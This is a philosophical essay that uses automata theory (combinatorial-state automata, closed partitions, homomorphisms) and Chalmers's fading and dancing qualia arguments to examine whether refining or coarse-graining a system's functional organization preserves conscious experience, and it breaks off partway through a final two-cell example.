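# Refinement and coarse-graining: which changes in organizational detail preserve consciousness

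## Automata, implementation and the question about detail

Many philosophers and neuroscientists think that a brain is conscious because of how its parts interact, and that what the parts are made of matters only insofar as it affects that interaction. This view, called functionalism, leaves open how much of the interaction matters. A brain has an organization of molecules, a much simpler organization of neurons, and a still simpler organization of large regions. Anyone who ties consciousness to organization therefore has to decide what happens to consciousness when the amount of detail changes.

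Refinement keeps every distinction in the original organization and usually adds more. Coarse-graining treats some states that were distinct as the same. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, give an example from physics. Grouping together all the arrangements of gas molecules that produce the same temperature and pressure describes the same gas at a lower resolution. The question is whether either change preserves experience, meaning what it is like to be the subject, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Answering it requires an exact definition of organization, which is available from automata theory, the branch of computer science that studies abstract machines.

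### A machine with three cells

An automaton consists of a set of states, a set of inputs, a set of outputs and a table of rules that determine the next state and the output from the current state and input. A subway turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, a push locks it again, and a push while it is locked changes nothing. A steel turnstile and a wooden one can follow the same table, which is much of the appeal of automata for functionalists.

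The turnstile's state has no parts, whereas a brain's state has billions, one or more for each neuron. To describe systems like the brain, Chalmers's *On implementing a computation* (1994) uses the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose overall state is a list of component states. Each component has its own rule for its next state, which can depend on the input and on the current states of all the components.

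A very small CSA will do for most purposes. It has three cells, x, y and z, each holding 0 or 1, and an input u that is also 0 or 1. The output at any moment is the value of x. With a prime marking the next value, the rules are:

- x′ = y
- y′ = x XOR u
- z′ = z XOR x

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The x and y cells come from *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), which uses them as a toy model of a system that feeds back on itself. The z cell is an addition that gives the machine some surplus detail.

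Start the machine with x at 1 and the other cells at 0, and set the input to 1. On the first step x takes the old value of y, which is 0. Cell y becomes 1 XOR 1, which is 0, and z becomes 0 XOR 1, which is 1. Two more steps, with inputs 1 and 0, give this run:

| Moment | x | y | z | Input u | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
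| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

Cell z flips after every moment when x is 1, so it tracks whether x has been 1 an odd or even number of times. Neither the other cells nor the output depends on z. The machine's states at moments 0 and 3 differ only in z, so it would give the same outputs forever from either state if it received the same inputs. The x and y cells therefore form a smaller automaton on their own, which is a coarse-graining of the whole machine.

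Three cells allow eight states, and with two possible inputs the full table has sixteen transitions. The run above used three of them.

### When a physical system implements an automaton

An automaton is a mathematical object, so we need an account of when a physical system implements one. Chalmers gave the fullest version of his account in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2012. On his definition, a physical system implements an automaton when there is a mapping from the system's physical states, inputs and outputs to those of the automaton that preserves every transition in the automaton's table. If the table sends state S with input I to state S′ with output O, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, this must reliably cause it to enter a physical state that maps to S′ and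 produce an output that maps to O.

Three electronic registers with a clock and a little logic between them can meet this condition for the three-cell machine. The mapping counts a high voltage in a register as 1 and a low voltage as 0. It is many-to-one, since a vast number of slightly different voltages and arrangements of electrons all count as "x is 1". The circuit must take the registers from any voltages that map to one row of the table to voltages that map to the correct next row.

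The condition covers transitions that never happen. If someone had set the registers to 1, 1, 0 and held the input at 0, the circuit would have gone to 1, 1, 1. A film of the run above shows the correct four states in order, but there is no fact about what the film would have done from 1, 1, 0, so it does not implement the automaton. Chalmers similarly argues that a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

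Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton. His reason was that one can take the rock's successive physical states over some period, say from 12:00 to 12:07, and group them after the fact to match whatever sequence the automaton requires. Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that such a grouping fits a single run and does not guarantee that the rock would have made the right transitions under slightly different conditions, or from states that never came up.

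For a CSA he adds that each component must correspond to its own physical region. Suppose we number the eight states of the three-cell machine from 0 to 7, reading x, y and z as binary digits, and build a rotary switch with eight positions that turns, on each tick, to the position the table prescribes. We could then define each cell's value by the pointer's position, so that x is 1 when the pointer is anywhere from 4 to 7 and z is 1 when it is at an odd number. Formally, every rule would hold. But the switch has only one moving part, and nothing in it corresponds to three cells that influence each other. The region requirement therefore excludes it as an implementation of the CSA, although it does implement the plain eight-state automaton.

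When an automaton's states are bare labels, requiring only reliable transitions allows some odd implementations. Chalmers found that a system implements any such automaton whose input-output behavior it matches, provided it also contains a dial and a record of its past inputs. A box with these additions that always prints 0 would count as implementing a program that checks whether each input is prime and prints 0 whatever it finds. When states are made of separate components, the same trick requires a system that grows exponentially. Every component has to carry a trace of every component from the previous step, so a three-component system triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps.

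Chalmers admits that fake implementations of astronomical size still satisfy his definition in principle, though he thinks they should not. He also admits that requiring components to occupy separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can keep the same component in different places at different times. He suggests that some weaker kind of independence between components might be enough. Neither problem undermines the definition for brains and machines of realistic size.

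Another objection to the emphasis on unused transitions concerns consciousness more directly. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to machine consciousness, includes the philosopher Colin Klein's version, which is that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Tim Maudlin made a similar point in 1989, asking whether blocking a currently idle connection could really alter what a system experiences. Kanai and Ma reply that in a circuit like the one above, the parts that would respond differently are also active on the actual run, since the machine reads and rewrites the y register at every step. That is a fair answer for two or three registers, but a brain has many connections that stay idle throughout any one brief experience, and the objection still has some force for them.

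### Organizational invariance and the problem of grain

So far nothing connects implementation to experience. Functionalists most often connect them through the principle of organizational invariance. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) states that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain has qualitatively identical ones. Chalmers defines functional organization as a set of components, the possible states of each, and the way each component's state depends on the input and the earlier states of all the components, which is exactly what a CSA specifies. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, because a sleeping twin with the same organization does not share the waking twin's experience. Chalmers proposes the principle as a law about the actual world and supports it with thought experiments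 in which silicon chips replace neurons one by one. Those who think that consciousness needs a particular biochemistry reject it.

The phrase "fine enough grain" does not by itself specify how much detail is required. Grain is the level of detail at which one distinguishes a system's parts and their states. Chalmers notes that at a very coarse grain a brain probably realizes an organization with two components, one for each hemisphere, and nobody expects that organization to determine anyone's experience. He requires a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, "although a coarser level might also work".

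Asking which automaton a brain really implements does not identify the right grain, because by Chalmers's definition a system that implements a complex automaton also implements many simpler ones, all of them objectively. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) therefore argue that the transition structure alone cannot determine the right grain, so an independent criterion is needed. Their companion paper on simulated consciousness leaves the choice of criterion as an open problem. Chandaria and colleagues call the right grain the critical level, which is the coarsest description that still retains everything relevant to consciousness. They call the idea of a single such level an idealization, since a theory may place necessary conditions at several levels at once.

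### Two ways to change a brain

Suppose that a certain brain has its experience because it implements a particular automaton, M. M has a component for each neuron, and the components have enough states to determine how the brain would behave. Engineers might build two machines from M that separate the question about detail into parts.

One of them copies the brain with everything M has for each neuron, plus the individual ion channels and the proteins at each synapse, which M does not distinguish. It is a refinement of M as long as the added detail leaves M's transitions intact, just as the three-cell machine is a refinement of its x and y cells.

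The other machine keeps only the spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send one another. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of large-scale brain models, covers a fruit fly model of this sort with 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Its neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units: each adds up its input, lets the total drain away over time, and sends a spike when the total crosses a threshold. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses the same equations to simulate the fly's nerve cord as well as its brain. One adjustable number sets the strength of the synapses, and each neurotransmitter is treated as simply excitatory or inhibitory, with glutamate, for example, counted as inhibitory. For the human brain, researchers have so far built a spiking model of only one cortical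 hemisphere.

A spike-only version of the conscious brain would merge many states that are distinct in M, so it would not implement M. If the current spikes and inputs determined the next spikes, it would implement a coarser image of M. If they did not, it would be only an approximation, and the case would be even harder to judge.

Whether the two machines share the brain's experience depends on two separate claims:

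1. Preservation under refinement: if a system has an experience because it implements M, then any system that implements a refinement of M, and is in a corresponding state, has the same experience.
2. Preservation under coarse-graining: if a system has an experience because it implements M, then any system that implements a coarser image of M, and is in a corresponding state, has the same experience, even if it does not implement M.

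One can accept the refinement claim and reject the coarse-graining claim, on the ground that only the loss of detail can remove what an experience requires. One can also doubt both, for instance because extra detail might itself alter experience. The coarse-graining claim needs a limit in any case. Merging all the states of M, together with its inputs and outputs, yields an automaton with a single state, which every physical system implements. Without a limit, the claim would therefore imply that every stone has the experience of every conscious brain. The serious version is that merging preserves experience up to some level of coarseness. For the spike-only machine, the dispute is over whether that level is finer or coarser than the spikes.

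## Why implementing a finer automaton implements every coarser image

By a short theorem, a physical system that implements an automaton also implements every coarser image of that automaton. So a copy of the brain that keeps every distinction in M and adds ion channels still implements M. A system that implements the coarser image need not implement the finer automaton. The theorem applies to adding machines as well as brains, so it cannot show by itself what happens to experience, but anyone who argues that refinement preserves experience relies on it.

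### Homomorphisms and closed partitions

A homomorphism from an automaton M onto an automaton N consists of three maps, one for states, one for inputs and one for outputs, all written h. Whenever M in state S with input I goes to state S′ and gives output O, then N in state h(S) with input h(I) must go to h(S′) and give h(O). "Onto" means that every state, input and output of N comes from at least one in M.

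If h is one-to-one, N is M with new labels, and h is an isomorphism. If h merges several states of M into one state of N, then N is a coarser image of M, and M is a refinement of N.

Merging the states of M into groups, with each state in exactly one group, produces an automaton only if the current group and the input determine the next group. A grouping that meets this condition is called a closed partition. If two states are in the same group, the same input must take both to the same next group, which may differ from the one they started in.

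Closed partitions and coarser images describe the same thing. A homomorphism groups together the states that it sends to the same state of the coarser automaton N, and by definition their successors under the same input also share a group. Conversely, the groups of a closed partition can serve as the states of N. Closure guarantees that each group and input lead to exactly one next group, so N has a well-defined transition table. If states in one group give different outputs, the output map must merge those outputs too.

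Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns based an algebraic theory of machines on closed partitions, which engineers could use to split a large machine into smaller ones. *Closed Partition Lattice and Machine Decomposition* (2002) gives efficient algorithms for finding the closed partitions of a finite machine, so computing a machine's coarser images from its table is routine.

### The proof

If a physical system P implements M under a mapping f, and h is a homomorphism from M onto N, then P implements N under the mapping that applies f and then h.

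1. Take any row of N's table, say from state A with input J to state A′ with output B.
2. Suppose P is in a physical state s and receives a physical input i that the combined mapping sends to A and J. Let S be f(s) and I be f(i), so that h(S) = A and h(I) = J.
3. Because P implements M, s and i reliably cause P to enter a state s′ and give an output o, where f(s′) and f(o) are the next state and output that M's table lists for S and I.
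4. Because h is a homomorphism, it sends that next state to A′ and that output to B. So P has entered a state that maps to A′ and given an output that maps to B, as N's table requires.

Only step 3 involves physical causes, and these are the same causes that make P implement M, so P needs no additional mechanism to implement N. The argument starts from an arbitrary row of N's table, so it also covers transitions that P never goes through.

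Chalmers thought we should expect this. He remarked that his own desktop computer was running a text editor, a clock program and various sub-computations of these all at once. He did not think this made implementation trivial, because very few physical systems implement any given complex automaton.

### Every image of the three-cell machine

The three-cell machine has the rules x′ = y, y′ = x XOR u and z′ = z XOR x, and its output is x. Dropping the surplus cell z groups the eight states into four pairs, such as (1, 0, 0) with (1, 0, 1). This partition is closed and gives a four-state image with the same output as the original.

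A less obvious image uses the parity of x and y. Let p = x XOR y, so that p is 1 when the two cells differ. On the next step p becomes y XOR x XOR u, which is p XOR u. The current p and the input therefore determine the next p, which gives a two-state image that flips whenever the input is 1. But this image loses the output, because p is 1 both when x = 1 and y = 0 and when x = 0 and y = 1, and these two states give different outputs. The homomorphism has to merge both outputs into a single blank one.

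| States in the image | What it keeps | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | x, y and z | the original rules | x |
| 4 | x and y | x′ = y, y′ = x XOR u | x |
| 2 | p = x XOR y | p′ = p XOR u | lost |
| 1 | nothing | no change | lost |

Keeping only x does not give an automaton, because x and the input do not determine the next x. In the run from the previous section, x is 0 at moments 1 and 2, but it stays at 0 after moment 1 and changes to 1 after moment 2. The difference does not come from the input, because the next x is just the present y.

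As long as the two inputs stay distinct, the table lists every possible image. Because every rule is an XOR, the difference between two states changes in the same way whatever inputs they both receive. A difference in y becomes a difference in x on the next step. A difference in x becomes a difference in y and also switches the difference in z on or off. Every difference returns to its original form after four steps, and the machine can get from any state to any other in four steps with suitable inputs. So if a closed partition groups two states together, it must also group together every other pair that differs in the same way.

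This leaves few options. A partition that ignores only differences in z gives the four-state image. One that ignores a difference in both x and y must also ignore z, which gives the parity image. If a partition ignores a difference in only one of x and y, then one step later it must ignore a difference in the other as well, and everything merges into one state. Treating the two inputs as the same also merges everything, because the input alone decides whether y becomes 0 or 1.

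The four-state image is the smallest that keeps the output, because the next two outputs are the present x and y. Kanai and Ma use a general version of this construction, merging any two states that would give the same outputs under every sequence of future inputs.

The x cell alone is a part of the machine but not an image of it. Curtis (1967), in *Generalized Decomposition Theory of Finite Sequential Machines*, a NASA report on building machines out of smaller ones, allows a smaller machine to receive "carry inputs" from the others. The x cell is then a machine of its own, with y as its carry input. A region of the brain is normally a part in this sense, because its next state depends on signals from other regions. The next state of a coarser image must depend only on its own present state and the inputs to the whole system.

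### Why the converse fails

A device with registers for x and y but no third register implements the four-state automaton. It would also implement the three-cell machine only if each of its states divided into two kinds, one for z = 0 and one for z = 1, and its physics switched between them whenever x is 1. A two-register device need not do this, unless it happens to keep some further trace of its past, such as a record of its inputs.

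We also can't calculate z from x and y. In the earlier run, x is 1 and y is 0 at both moment 0 and moment 3, but z is 0 at moment 0 and 1 at moment 3. An implementation of the coarser automaton determines which group of states follows which, but not what happens inside each group.

*The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) addresses the closely related software engineering problem of proving that a detailed, low-level specification of a system correctly implements a more abstract, high-level one. A refinement mapping takes states of the low-level specification to states of the high-level one. It leaves the externally visible part of each state unchanged, takes starting states to starting states, and takes each step to a permitted step or to no change. It must also meet a condition for requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". If such a mapping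 exists, the low-level specification implements the high-level one.

Here, for one specification to "implement" another only requires that every visible behavior of the first is also a visible behavior of the second, which is much weaker than Chalmers's definition. Abadi and Lamport describe a high-level specification for a three-bit clock that displays only its lowest bit. A device that alternately displays 0 and 1, and has no other state, satisfies this specification. But there is no refinement mapping from the device to the clock, because the lowest bit does not determine the other two.

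Their solution is to add a history variable to the low-level specification, which is a piece of state that records past steps without affecting the behavior. For the two-register device, z itself could serve as the history variable. This is harmless in a correctness proof, where the variable exists only on paper. It would not be legitimate under Chalmers's definition, because adding z to a system's description does not give the system a physical state corresponding to z.

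### Images of systems with parts

The proof above treats each state as a single item, but the components of a CSA must correspond to distinct physical regions. The theorem therefore needs a further condition on h to hold for CSAs.

The x and y cells can be described by p and x instead without losing information, since y = p XOR x. The new rules are p′ = p XOR u and x′ = p XOR x, which together make a proper two-component CSA. As a plain four-state automaton, it is the old one with new labels. However, the device with one register for x and one for y does not implement the new CSA, because p depends on both registers and x depends on the first, so the two components overlap in the x register.

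The difference is physical. In a device that stores p and x separately, we can flip x without changing p. In the device that stores x and y, flipping the x register also flips p, so changing x without changing p requires flipping both registers.

The rotary switch from the previous section fails for the same reason. Chalmers shows that without the requirement of separate regions, every system that implements the plain automaton would also implement the CSA.

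For the theorem to carry over to CSAs, the components of N must depend on non-overlapping sets of M's components. The region for a component of N then combines the regions of the M components it depends on, and these combined regions are distinct because the original ones were. Dropping z meets this condition, as does the parity image, which has only one component. A brain model that gives one state to each of many separate clusters of neurons also meets it, provided the merging is closed. If a model's variables are several patterns of activity spread across the same neurons, the brain can implement the model as a plain automaton without implementing it as a CSA.

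Computers with virtual memory break the rule about separate regions. For them, Chalmers suggests a two-stage definition in which the system implements a more complex CSA in the ordinary way, and that CSA stands in some suitable mathematical relation to the original one. The relation must be stricter than a relabeling of overall states. Otherwise the definition would again admit the version with p and x, as well as the rotary switch, which we can describe as a CSA with a single eight-valued component and then relabel. How much stricter the relation must be is an open question.

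Kanai and Ma are more permissive, arguing that a system's real units might be combinations of its physical elements, such as a weighted sum of several hardware variables. If XOR counts as a kind of addition, p is such a combination, so on their view p and x might describe the device as well as x and y do. They leave open which set of units is the system's own.

In *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, Brown (2012) raises a different doubt, suggesting that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations much like those that CSAs were supposed to rule out. The three-cell machine has an input, but Chalmers proposes using CSAs without inputs for a person who is paralyzed, blind and deaf, and Brown's point would matter in that case. The composition proof does not remove this problem, because a trivial implementation of M is also a trivial implementation of every image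 of M.

### Grain in time

So far, one step of M has corresponded to one step of N. Models at different levels of detail seldom match step for step. For example, a neuron's ion channels open and close many times while its overall activity hardly changes.

Abadi and Lamport's refinement mappings cover some of these cases, because a step of the detailed system may map to no change in the coarser one. Imagine two clocks that display hours and minutes and track seconds internally, one advancing a second at a time and the other ten seconds at a time. Rounding the time down to the nearest ten seconds maps the fine clock onto the coarse one, with nine steps that change nothing for every step that does. No mapping works in the other direction, because the coarse clock's display can change every six steps, while the fine clock has to go through fifty-nine internal steps between display changes.

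Looking at a machine less often can also reveal new images. If we inspect the three-cell machine on every second tick, x follows its own rule, because the value of x two ticks ahead equals the next y, which is the present x XOR u. In the earlier run, x and u are both 1 at moment 0, and x is 0 at moment 2, which fits the rule. So x alone is an image of the two-tick machine, though it is not an image of the machine inspected at every tick. This image leaves out the outputs on the ticks in between.

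The composition proof still applies when a device is inspected less often. If the device implements M, then inspected every second tick it implements the two-tick version of M, whose inputs are pairs of M's inputs. It therefore also implements every image of the two-tick version. Any partition closed over one step is also closed over two, so inspecting less often keeps every existing image and can add new ones.

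Chalmers mentions a choice of this kind when he asks whether writing a symbol and moving the head of a Turing machine count as one transition or two, and he thinks little depends on the answer. That is reasonable for identifying which programs a computer is running, but less reasonable for listing a system's coarser levels, because the choice then determines whether x has any dynamics of its own.

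### Changing the definition of implementation

The theorem depends on the definition of implementation. Several philosophers have proposed other definitions, and some of these change which of an automaton's coarser images a system also implements.

Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, argued that matching physical states to computational states one by one could not answer Putnam's claim about rocks. In *Computational versus Causal Complexity* (2001), Scheutz proposed basing implementation instead on bisimulation, a relation that pairs states of one system with states of another. Paired states must give the same output, and whenever one can take a step on some input, the other must be able to take a matching step so that the resulting states are also paired. A state can have several partners. This flexibility also helps software engineers. Manolios showed in *Brief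 Announcement* that when relations replace functions, a refinement map always exists if one system refines another, without the need for history variables.

Under this definition the theorem still holds for every image that keeps the output, since one can chain the pairs from P to M with the pairs from M to N. But bisimulation is symmetric. Pairing each state of the two-cell machine with the two states of the three-cell machine that have the same x and y gives a bisimulation, so the two-register device would implement the three-cell machine even though it has no z.

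Scheutz accepts consequences of this kind. He concludes that a system's computational complexity and its causal complexity can differ, and says the implications for functionalism are unclear. On his account, adding or removing a cell like z makes no difference to what a system implements. The parity image gives no output, so to compare it with the full machine we would have to blank out the machine's outputs too. Every state of the machine would then be bisimilar to the single state of the one-state automaton, and we could not distinguish the parity image from an image that keeps nothing.

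The theorem may also fail if we adopt Chalmers's suggested "uniformity" clause, which would require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition in the automaton's table. He proposed the clause to exclude the astronomically large fake implementations. Suppose an engineer builds the three-cell machine with two circuits for updating y, a transistor gate that works when z is 0 and a mechanical relay that works when z is 1. Each row of the three-cell table specifies z, so a single mechanism carries it out. Once we drop z, either mechanism may carry out the same row of the smaller table. If that counts as a lack of uniformity, the device implements the three-cell machine but not its four-state image.

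The clause has to allow some variety underneath a transition, since no two runs of the same circuit are identical in every detail. But it also has to specify how much variety is too much, and Chalmers says that it is not obvious how to spell it out. Until someone does, we cannot tell whether a brain that implements a detailed automaton counts as implementing its coarser images.

In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla holds that a system implements a model when the model accurately describes the system. An accurate model can omit detail, so a description of a computer in a high-level programming language may be accurate even though it leaves out the circuits. To that extent, a coarser image of an accurate model is also accurate. But Rescorla denies that having the same pattern of transitions is enough for implementation. In his example, an architect orders an elevator that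 follows a certain table and receives a stationary box in which a red light turns on or off whenever the elevator should have changed floors. The box matches the table perfectly, but it does not implement the elevator model because it cannot be on the second floor.

The elevator example is an isomorphism, so it doesn't depend on merging states. It shows that on Rescorla's view the map h has to respect what the states are as well as how they follow one another. This limits the theorem's use when the goal is to build an elevator. But a functionalist who thinks that experience depends only on the pattern of organization can treat that pattern as the model, and then Rescorla's requirement excludes nothing.

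Kanai and Ma make the largest change. They ask which groupings of a system's physical states, which they call intrinsic partitions, belong to the system itself. One of their conditions is a stronger form of closure, in which the present group, the input and any admissible intervention on the system must together determine the next group. Their other conditions include requirements that physical processes in the system support the transitions and that the groups be distinguished by causal role rather than by an observer's interpretation. A system can have intrinsic partitions at several grains, but a coarser partition must meet the conditions itself.

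The parity image shows how this can fail. Kanai and Ma allow setting x to a chosen value as an intervention in their two-cell example. Suppose p is 1 and x is set to 0. If x was 1 and y was 0, p drops to 0. If x was already 0 and y was 1, p stays at 1. The current value of p therefore does not determine its value after the intervention, so the parity partition is not intrinsic. Dropping z still works, because interventions on x and y have predictable effects on x and y, and interventions on z do not affect them. Of the four images in the table, only the parity image is ruled out.

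Many coarser descriptions of brains would face the same problem. Suppose a model describes a cluster of neurons by how many are firing, and an experimenter forces one particular neuron to fire. The number rises by one if that neuron was silent and stays the same if it was already firing, so the old number alone doesn't determine the new one. The model can pass the test only if the admissible interventions are also coarse, such as raising the number by one without specifying which neuron starts firing. Kanai and Ma say that a system's own physical organization must constrain which interventions are admissible, which leaves it unclear whether forcing a single neuron to fire is admissible.

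## What organizational invariance implies in each direction

The composition theorem determines which automata a system implements, but getting from an automaton to an experience requires a further premise. For most functionalists that premise is organizational invariance, which Chalmers defends with two thought experiments about replacing neurons with silicon chips. Both change the material while keeping the organization fixed, so neither bears directly on adding or merging detail. But a chip that replaces a neuron leaves out the neuron's internal detail, and much of the question about merging depends on what justifies that omission.

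### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. The fading qualia argument targets the view that a system could share a brain's organization and yet experience nothing. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same functional organization as a person watching a basketball game, but has no experience.
2. A series of systems then leads from the person to Robot, each with one more neuron swapped for a chip. The chip takes in the signals its neuron received and sends out the signals its neuron would have sent. Every system in the series therefore has the person's organization and behavior.
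3. Somewhere along the series, experience either stops abruptly or fades.
4. If it stops abruptly, swapping a single neuron wipes out a whole field of vivid experience. That would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature, unlike any we know.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle, Joe, sees tepid pink where the person sees bright red. Joe still says and judges that the uniforms are bright, because his organization is the same as the person's.
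6. Joe is then conscious and rational, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences. That is much harder to believe than that nothing fades.
7. So Robot is conscious after all.

Since the principle is a claim about the actual world, Chalmers can grant that a being like Joe is logically possible. He also considers John Searle's suggestion that the patient might realize he was going blind while hearing his own voice report a red object. Chalmers answers that a new belief would need something in the system to correspond to it, and the system's organization has not changed.

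Most critics attack step 6. People do make enormous mistakes about their own experience, and some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that such patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Ned Block answers that Joe's introspection is failing completely, which looks like an impairment too. Mogensen (2025) reports this answer with some sympathy in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Calling Joe healthy because he is organized like a healthy person assumes that organization settles whether he is impaired, which is the point in dispute. Block seems right about that, although Joe still draws one belief from another normally, and patients who deny their blindness do not.

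Mogensen has another way out, in which nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity. After enough replacements, it is unclear whether the thing in the skull still counts as a brain. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the person's vivid experience, but he determinately has no other experience, such as a dim one. So experience neither fades nor stops at an identifiable neuron.

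The proposal needs a second assumption, because the engineers could replace all the visual neurons first. Joe might then lose his visual experience without noticing, while keeping his other experiences. To rule this out, Mogensen assumes that the parts of a conscious pattern are conscious only as parts of the whole. Chalmers accepts a view of this kind but denies that consciousness can have borderline cases. Mogensen finds that denial hard to reconcile with the gradual evolution of conscious animals from single cells.

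A biological theorist can therefore accept both assumptions and still resist the argument. But the two claims about detail start from a system that is conscious because it implements an automaton, and a biological theorist rejects that starting point anyway.

### Dancing qualia

The fading argument leaves open whether Robot sees blue where the person sees red. The systems in between could have intermediate colors and still be right about every distinction they report. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument:

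1. Suppose that the person has a red experience and a silicon system with the same organization has a blue one.
2. Replace the brain a tenth at a time. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them. So two neighboring systems in the series, differing in at most a tenth of their makeup, have noticeably different experiences.
3. Take the circuit in which those neighbors differ. Install its silicon version beside the neural one, with a switch that decides which of the two drives the rest of the brain.
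4. Each flip of the switch turns one system into the other, so the experience jumps between, say, red and blue.
5. The organization stays the same throughout, so the person never judges or reports that anything has changed, even while staring at the apple.
6. A rational person who is paying attention would notice such a change. So the two systems cannot differ in experience.

The switch replaces at most a tenth of the brain because, if it replaced half, someone could say that each flip creates a new person, who would have no reason to notice anything. Chalmers thinks the limit might go as high as 20 or 25 percent. Because of the limit, the argument cannot rule out very slight differences in experience, such as one between two neighboring shades of dark red, and he is content to leave those open.

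Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, object that experience can change without anyone experiencing the change. Flipping the switch from the neural circuit to the silicon one disconnects a system that was seeing red and connects one that sees blue. Neither system has had both experiences, so there is no reason for either to experience a transition. They think Chalmers reaches his absurd result only by describing a single "I" who sees first one color and then the other. They don't insist that there are two people, since one can reasonably count people by physical makeup or by organization, but they object that the argument assumes there is only one.

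The limit of a tenth partly answers the objection, since CarboBob and SiliBob share nine tenths of a brain, including everything stored there about the previous moment. Chalmers also points out that molecules in an ordinary brain are replaced or rearranged all the time without any effect on its organization. If such changes could alter experience unnoticed, our own color experiences might be changing now. This doesn't close the logical gap, but it makes the objection harder to accept. Chalmers originally thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but according to Mogensen he has since reversed that ranking.

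### Adding detail

Suppose we accept organizational invariance, because of either argument or for some other reason. To apply it to refinement, we can call an automaton in a given state sufficient for an experience if every system that implements the automaton and is in that state has the experience. Chalmers puts his own thesis in this form when he claims that, for some computation, anything that implements it has a mind.

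Let automaton B in state b be sufficient for an experience E. Let C be a refinement of B, with a homomorphism h from C onto B, and let a physical system P implement C in a state that h sends to b. By the composition theorem, P also implements B in state b, so P has E.

So any refinement of a sufficient automaton is also sufficient. When B has several components, the proof also needs the condition from the previous section that those components draw on separate sets of C's components.

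The principle requires two systems to match at only one sufficiently fine grain. If it required a match at every grain, it would not cover a copy of the brain with extra organization, which might block the proof. But it would also not cover Robot, whose chips do not match neurons at the grain of molecules.

The dancing argument assumes that one particular refinement preserves experience. Chalmers takes it that after the engineers install the silicon circuit, but before anyone flips the switch, the person still sees red because the new circuit affects nothing. In his main version, the spare circuit receives the same signals as the neural one and updates its own state, but sends nothing back. It is like cell z in the three-cell machine, which tracks x while nothing depends on it. The brain with the spare circuit therefore implements a refinement of the brain's original automaton. Someone who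 thought that added organization could disturb experience would object at step 3, so the dancing argument is not independent evidence for the refinement claim.

The claim depends instead on the word "every" in the definition of sufficiency. Anyone who denies the claim must hold that no automaton is sufficient in this sense, which is the position of theories that allow a system only one conscious grain.

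Closure under refinement guarantees that E is present in P, but not that E is the only experience there. If C were sufficient for some other experience, P would have both. Chalmers accepts that one physical space can hold two minds. He imagines a demon that simulates a brain by doing the work of all its neurons and eventually memorizes the whole calculation. On his view, the simulated system then has experiences inside the demon's head that the demon doesn't share.

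### Merging detail

The principle applies to any organization fine enough to determine behavior. For the brain, Chalmers says this is probably "the neural level or higher". Let M again be the automaton with a component for each neuron, and let N be a coarser image of M.

If N is still fine enough, the principle applies to N directly, so a system that implements N has the brain's experience whether or not it implements M. If N is too coarse, the principle doesn't settle whether a system that implements N but not M has that experience. It implies that systems with the same organization have the same experience, but not that systems with different organizations have different experiences. It therefore gives no grounds for saying that a simplified brain must lack what the original had.

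The claim that experience survives the merging of M into N means that N is sufficient for the experience, so every system that implements N and is in the right state has it. By the composition theorem, the brain implements N as well as M. If N is sufficient, its sufficiency does not depend on the merging, and M is sufficient because it refines N.

We can check a version of this with the three-cell machine if we replace experience with the outputs a device will give from its present state. The full machine in state 1, 0, 0 is sufficient for a certain pattern of responses to future inputs, and so is its four-state image in state 1, 0, which omits z. The responses never depended on z, though someone used to thinking of the machine as having three cells might say that they survived a loss of detail. The parity image is not sufficient, because it merges states with different outputs. Knowing which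 images are sufficient settles whether refinement or coarse-graining preserves the responses.

The dispute about the spike-only machine is similar. One person says that it lacks the brain's experience, because experience is preserved only when detail is kept or added. Another says that it has the experience, because merging states that differ only in details other than spikes preserves it. Both can accept closure under refinement. They disagree about whether the spike-level automaton is sufficient for the experience, and so about which automaton to use as the reference when judging what has been added or lost.

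If we know only that M is sufficient for consciousness, we can conclude that every refinement of M is also sufficient. We can conclude nothing about M's coarser images, except that the one-state automaton is too coarse, so any other merger of states needs its own argument.

The answer can also depend on how specifically we describe the experience. N might be too coarse for one exact shade of red but sufficient for seeing something reddish, or for being conscious at all. Any automaton sufficient for the exact shade is also sufficient for the vaguer descriptions, so they allow at least as much merging.

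### More than one coarsest automaton

If a sufficient automaton has finitely many states, we can keep merging them until no further merge would leave the automaton sufficient. The result is a critical grain. Merging in a different order can lead to a different critical grain.

Suppose a machine has two cells, a and b, and an input u. The rule for a is a′ = a XOR u, so a tracks whether the number of 1s in the input has been odd or even. The rule for b is b′ = u, so b stores the latest input. Neither cell affects the other, so dropping either one leaves a machine that does only what the remaining cell did.

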